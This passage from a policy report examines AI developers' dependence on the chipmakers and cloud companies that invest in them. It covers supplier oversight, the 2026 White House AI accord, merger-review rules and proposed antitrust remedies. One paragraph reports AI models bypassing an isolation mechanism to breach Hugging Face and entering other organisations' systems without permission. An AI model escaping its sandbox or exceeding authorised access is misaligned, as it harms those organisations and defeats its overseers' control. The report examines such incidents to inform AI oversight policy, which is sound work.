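Nvidia loses sales when a developer slows down. It has even less reason to refuse an unsafe developer's order on its own, because AMD or Google might fill the order and the developer would go ahead anyway. If the suppliers agreed to refuse such orders, they would run the same kind of legal risk as developers that agreed to pause.

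Owning shares adds another loss. A delay that took 5% off Anthropic's offering price would cost Google more than $7 billion.

Company auditors work under strict rules on conflicts of interest. American securities regulations forbid an accounting firm to own shares in a company it audits, and since the collapse of the energy company Enron they have also limited the other services the firm can sell to that company. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. A chipmaker would have a far larger conflict of interest if it oversaw a developer that it partly owned and that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

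A supplier with the power to refuse unsafe customers could also abuse it. Google might find more fault with a developer that competed with Gemini than with Anthropic, in which it has invested, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google was being cautious or shutting out a rival.

Supporters of supplier oversight can reply that a disaster at any one developer would hurt a chipmaker with stakes in all of them, because governments might respond by restricting the whole industry.

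The American nuclear industry reasoned in much the same way after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The utilities feared that an accident at one plant would threaten them all, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. But the utilities, not the companies that sold them reactors, set up the institute, and it was backed by a government regulator that could close plants.

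Accidents in 2026 show a limit to this reply. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Nvidia owns shares in both developers and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, so it had more reason than most to care. Yet the accidents did not visibly harm its sales, and its revenue rose by a fifth in the quarter to 25 October.

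Chipmakers are therefore better suited to providing records than to judging safety. Governments can also check a sales record more easily than a chipmaker's opinion of its customer.

### What chipmakers have lobbied for

Nvidia has campaigned mainly against limits on sales. In May 2025 Huang called American export controls a failure. That August, while members of Congress were calling for location checks on exported chips, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. His concern is reasonable for remote off-switches but weaker for a chip that only answers a timed message.

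Nvidia then developed its own location software, which Avellar and Grunewald say uses the same response-time principle. Customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably won't. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Cloud companies have taken a different view when a rule would help them as buyers. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft supported it. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

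A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required cloud companies to record the identity and purpose of any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Google opposed the bill, which also covered many other things, and the governor vetoed it. These positions suggest that chip designers will resist oversight that reduces their sales or makes them police their customers, whatever stakes they hold in developers.

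### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The leaders of Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk of xAI also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to test it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

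*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord and Huang gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang also helped to shape the text. So a chipmaker can help bring developers together on safety. Nvidia owns shares in three of the other five signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI), but the idea came from Meta, in which Nvidia has no comparable stake.

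The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

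The accord that tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows its steps to be made law later, and Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

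Nvidia's duties under the accord apply to its own models, which are not among the most capable. The accord's four layers don't include checks on customers or on developers in which a signatory owns shares. Microsoft and Amazon, which host much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing and own shares in both, did not sign the accord.

The accord could still give investors a way around their conflict of interest. A chipmaker could agree to release money only when the developer's outside auditor reported that the developer's controls worked. The auditor would judge safety, and the chipmaker would apply financial pressure. This arrangement would work only if the auditor were independent of both companies.

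### Who controls the chipmaker?

A government that can tell a few suppliers whom to serve has power over every developer that depends on them. Akimitsu draws on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a state in such a position can cut opponents off and collect information from everything that passes through. Ansari warns that corrupt officials could misuse a chip registry, and that leading AI companies could shape the rules to keep out academic and open-source researchers.

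The American government has already used its power over chipmakers for purposes other than safety. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences.

Anthropic faced a more direct threat in February 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The formal order that followed was narrower, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Lacking a safety policy can lead to a developer losing its computing, but so can keeping to one.

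Chipmakers can also influence the government. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power. An agency that relied on Nvidia for most of its information about AI computing would find it harder to regulate Nvidia.

Ansari describes a proposal, not yet worked out in detail, for chips to carry out certain large training runs only if all or most of a group of governments approve. Ansari also cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's own chip industry, which would leave American suppliers with less to report or refuse. A domestic law could reduce the danger of misuse by specifying in advance which records suppliers must hand over and to whom, and by letting developers that lose their chip supply appeal to a court.

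## What have competition authorities done, and what remedies are proposed?

In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small software company that reportedly sold for about $700 million. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI did not need the Commission's approval, because most merger rules apply only when control of a company changes hands, and Nvidia did not gain control of OpenAI.

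### When a minority stake counts as a merger

In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids buying "any part" of another company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, with an exception for shares held purely as an investment. The duty to report a deal in advance is much narrower. A buyer must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days, before acquiring voting shares worth more than about $134 million. It doesn't have to report non-voting shares, whatever their value, or voting shares if it ends up with 10% or less of them and doesn't intend to take part in the company's business decisions.

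The European Commission reviews a deal only if the buyer gains lasting "decisive influence" over the company, and normally only if both companies have large sales. It can still challenge a smaller stake under the EU's general rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance, but usually only after the harm has begun.

Britain has a lower threshold for reviewing deals. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence", meaning the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without being able to decide it. The company must also have British sales above £100 million (£70 million until the end of 2024), or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the country. Since 2025 the CMA has also been able to review some purchases that meet neither condition if the buyer is very large. It generally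 has four months after a deal closes or becomes public to send it for an in-depth investigation.

Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic shows how much depends on votes.

| Rule | Google's non-voting 13.4% | The same stake with votes |
|---|---|---|
| American advance notice | No filing | Filing and a 30-day wait, because the stake exceeds 10% |
| American ban on harmful share purchases | The government can sue, but must overcome the investment exception | The same, with a stronger case |
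| EU merger review | None, because Google has no decisive influence | Probably none, because the founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
| British merger review | Possible, but the CMA found no material influence in 2024 | Possible, and a finding of influence would be more likely |

Nvidia bought such a small stake in Anthropic in November 2026 that it might not have had to file with American competition authorities even if the shares had carried votes.

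The government can also act long after a purchase. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors around 1918 and came to supply most of General Motors' paint and about half its fabrics. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled the stake illegal because it had helped du Pont win that business. A lower court would then have let du Pont keep the shares without most of the votes, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered du Pont to sell them.

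Like a chipmaker that invests in an AI developer, Du Pont was a supplier that owned part of a large customer. But Du Pont had votes and directors at General Motors, so the government would have a harder case against Google or Nvidia. The investors' defense would be weakest if they relied on the exception for pure investment, which is difficult to claim for a stake that came with a supply contract.

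### What the authorities decided

| Deal | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys Mellanox | European Commission | Approved, December 2019 | Nvidia would lack the ability and incentive to shut out rivals |
| Nvidia buys Arm | European Commission and FTC | Abandoned, February 2022 | The Commission opened an in-depth investigation and the FTC sued |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | European Commission | Not a merger, June 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
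| Microsoft hires Inflection's staff | CMA | Approved, September 2024 | It counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon's stake in Anthropic | CMA | Outside merger law, 27 September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined share were too small |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | CMA | Outside merger law, 19 November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
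| Nvidia buys Run:ai | European Commission | Approved, December 2024 | Customers would still have other compatible software |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | CMA | Outside merger law, 5 March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

The only deal in the table that failed was an outright takeover, Nvidia's $40 billion offer for Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. SOMO found that Nvidia's investing in start-ups accelerated after the deal collapsed. Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds between 2021 and 2025.

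Run:ai was too small for an automatic EU review, and the Commission examined the deal only because Italy asked it to. Nvidia challenged Italy's request in court.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows how an early stake can escape review. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft gained material influence with its first investment in July 2019. OpenAI sold nothing in Britain at the time, so the CMA saw no reason to investigate. When OpenAI came to lead the industry, the four-month deadline for challenging that investment had long passed, and the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it. Germany's competition authority faced a similar problem in 2023, because OpenAI had no substantial business there when Microsoft first invested.

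The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, and took 15 months to conclude that Microsoft did not have control. But it found from internal documents that Microsoft had used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, and that it could exert significant pressure because it supplied OpenAI's computing. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI had also found new investors and signed a deal with Apple.

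Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that, in most cases, it was replacing its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. The CMA gave this change particular weight. There is no public evidence that the inquiry caused it, but an investor under review has good reason to loosen its terms. The CMA also wrote that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

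The Google decision rested on Anthropic's alternatives to Google. Google had the right to consult with Anthropic's managers on important business issues, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed plenty of contact, most of it technical. The law firm Weil's account of the case stresses the non-exclusive contracts. This reasoning would apply much less to a small lab with one cloud supplier and one large investor.

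The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) treats Amazon's consultation rights and the computing contract as factors that could contribute to such influence, but Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold then in force. They almost certainly exceed the current threshold of £100 million a year. Anthropic's sales were roughly $16 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate Britain would need to provide only about 0.2% of its revenue to pass the threshold.

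In June 2024, the European Union's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but that officials would keep examining the exclusivity terms. The European Commission said little publicly about its reasons.

### Inquiries still open

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. According to Stan, the inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. It is the only known American inquiry to include Nvidia's wider portfolio. Semafor, a news site, reported in mid-November 2026 that the investigation was continuing, with no sign of criminal charges.

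Justice Department officials are also asking whether owning Hugging Face would let Nvidia hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed Reuters' report of the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

The *New York Times* reported another inquiry, in which the US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its licensing and hiring deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid a merger review (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". That would be hard to prove, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control and Groq still exists. But the argument is plausible, because the CMA had already treated Microsoft's similar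 deal with Inflection as a merger.

Stanciuc reports that investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger is about $53,000 a day. A full year of fines at that rate would total about $19 million, which Nvidia earns in gross profit in half an hour.

France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). It had warned in 2024 about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and in September 2025 its regulator said Nvidia had broken competition law.

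No authority had announced a review of Anthropic's $26 billion share placement by early December 2026. The CMA could still start one, since its four-month period for doing so would run until about March 2027.

In January 2026 the British government proposed to narrow the merger powers of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to Latham & Watkins' *UK government consults on significant legislative changes to merger control regime* (2026), the CMA would no longer be free to choose any measure when calculating companies' combined share of supply. CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* reports that the government also wants to write the factors that determine material influence into law, with a 15% stake as a possible minimum threshold. Amazon and Google each own slightly less than 15% of Anthropic, but the threshold would not be the only factor.

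The CMA supports most of the reforms. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that they do not go far enough, because the CMA has stretched its tests to reach deals with little connection to Britain and made the rules hard to predict. The complaint about predictability is fair, but a vague test also allowed the CMA not to treat Microsoft's lack of votes as decisive.

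### Proposed remedies

The mildest remedy is to make investors report large stakes, whether or not the stakes carry votes. The European Commission proposed a similar rule in 2014 for stakes in competitors, suppliers and customers. It would have covered stakes of about 20%, and stakes of 5% to 20% with extra rights such as a board seat or access to confidential information. Businesses objected to the paperwork, and the Commission dropped the idea. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would probably have qualified, but Nvidia's stake of under 1% would not.

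A monetary threshold would work better for companies this valuable. A duty to report any stake costing more than $1 billion would have covered most of the November placement while leaving out nearly all of Nvidia's 283 funding rounds. Smaller developers would lose little, unless the threshold were so low that they had to wait for approval while running out of cash. But notification only gives an authority information, and the authority still needs a legal ground to object.

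Capping a supplier's stake in a developer, or making the stake non-voting, protects the developer's formal independence. The largest stakes in Anthropic already have both limits, so a law would mainly stop future investors from demanding more. Neither limit would reduce the influence a supplier has from providing computing or credit.

A percentage cap would also be hardest on small developers, because the maximum investment would depend on the developer's value. A 10% cap would let a supplier invest $110 billion in a company worth $1.1 trillion, such as Anthropic, but only $100 million in a lab worth $1 billion.

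A non-discrimination rule would stop a chipmaker from favouring the developers it partly owns when it allocates chips. The FTC imposed a non-discrimination rule on the defence company Northrop Grumman in 2018, when it bought Orbital ATK, a maker of solid rocket motors. Northrop had to keep supplying rival missile makers on equal terms. The Pentagon bought the missiles, so it could monitor Northrop's compliance, but AI has no single customer that could do the same.

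Authorities would also have to define equal treatment during a shortage. Suppose a chipmaker has 100,000 chips and receives orders for 100,000, then 40,000, then 10,000 from a small lab. If it fills orders in sequence, the small lab gets nothing. If it cuts every order by a third, the small lab gets about 6,700 chips, but large customers will learn to order more than they need. A strict equal-treatment rule might forbid the early access and discounts that chipmakers now give to start-ups. The rule would have to cover cloud companies too, because they decide who rents most of the chips and keep many for their own models.

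The FTC also required Northrop to keep its competitors' technical information from its own missile teams. A similar rule could stop a cloud company's model developers from seeing the usage data and training plans of the labs it hosts. FTC staff documented this kind of access in 2025. Small labs would benefit most, since they have the least power to negotiate such protections.

An information firewall would make joint engineering harder, because Nvidia's engineers can't speed up a lab's model without seeing how it works. The firewall would have to separate those engineers from the staff who decide on investments or build competing models. It would also need an exception for safety findings, which developers already hesitate to share because of the antitrust risks Felstead describes.

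**Bans on stakes in several rivals.** In 2017 the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner proposed that large fund managers be limited to owning shares in one company in each concentrated industry, unless they held no more than 1% of the industry. A similar ban on chipmakers would remove any softening of competition caused by shared ownership. But Nvidia would have to choose one developer and would then have more reason to send it scarce chips, so the ban could create the favouritism that a non-discrimination rule is meant to prevent. Most of the new labs would also lose a backer.

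A narrower ban could cover only companies that build competing models. Amazon and Google would then have to sell Anthropic shares worth about $308 billion at the offering price, almost four times what Anthropic raised from the public. They would need years to sell the shares without depressing the price. Du Pont took about three years to dispose of its General Motors shares.

Governments could also offer developers public computing capacity. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One such site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so it could support only a few serious challengers at a time. A developer that trained there would not need a chipmaker's money for that run. Public funders could also support methods that use few chips.

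Public computing capacity would still consist largely of Nvidia's chips unless governments chose to buy others. SOMO, which wants public investment as well as stricter enforcement, warns that European projects built with Nvidia deepen the dependence they are supposed to reduce. During a shortage, public orders would also compete for chips with the small labs they are meant to help.

### Would restrictions help the richest companies?

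Google can spend any amount on Gemini, and Meta on its own models, without asking a competition authority, because no shares change hands. Independent labs have to raise money from others, so a law that delays or blocks investment by suppliers would hurt them. Opponents of restrictions can argue that a strict rule in 2023 might have kept Anthropic independent of Google and Amazon but, by cutting off their money, prevented it from becoming a serious competitor.

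Supporters of restrictions can reply that most of these remedies, such as a confidentiality wall or a duty to notify, change the terms of a deal without reducing the investment. They can argue that an investor that withdrew because it couldn't see a lab's data would have been paying partly for that data. They can also point out that three of the largest investors, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are among the richest technology companies.

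The objection is much stronger against caps and bans than against the milder rules, and stronger for small labs than for large ones. The leading developers can now replace a supplier's investment, so one appealing option is to restrict only stakes in developers above a certain size, say $50 billion, and let newer labs take money from any investor.

An exemption for small labs would have covered Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, which the CMA later found it could not reopen. The exemption would therefore need a second rule, allowing an authority to review an old stake again once the developer has grown. American law already permits this, as the du Pont case showed. Under such a rule, investors would pay less for a stake because a government might later make them sell it. This would cost small labs some funding, though probably less than a ban would.
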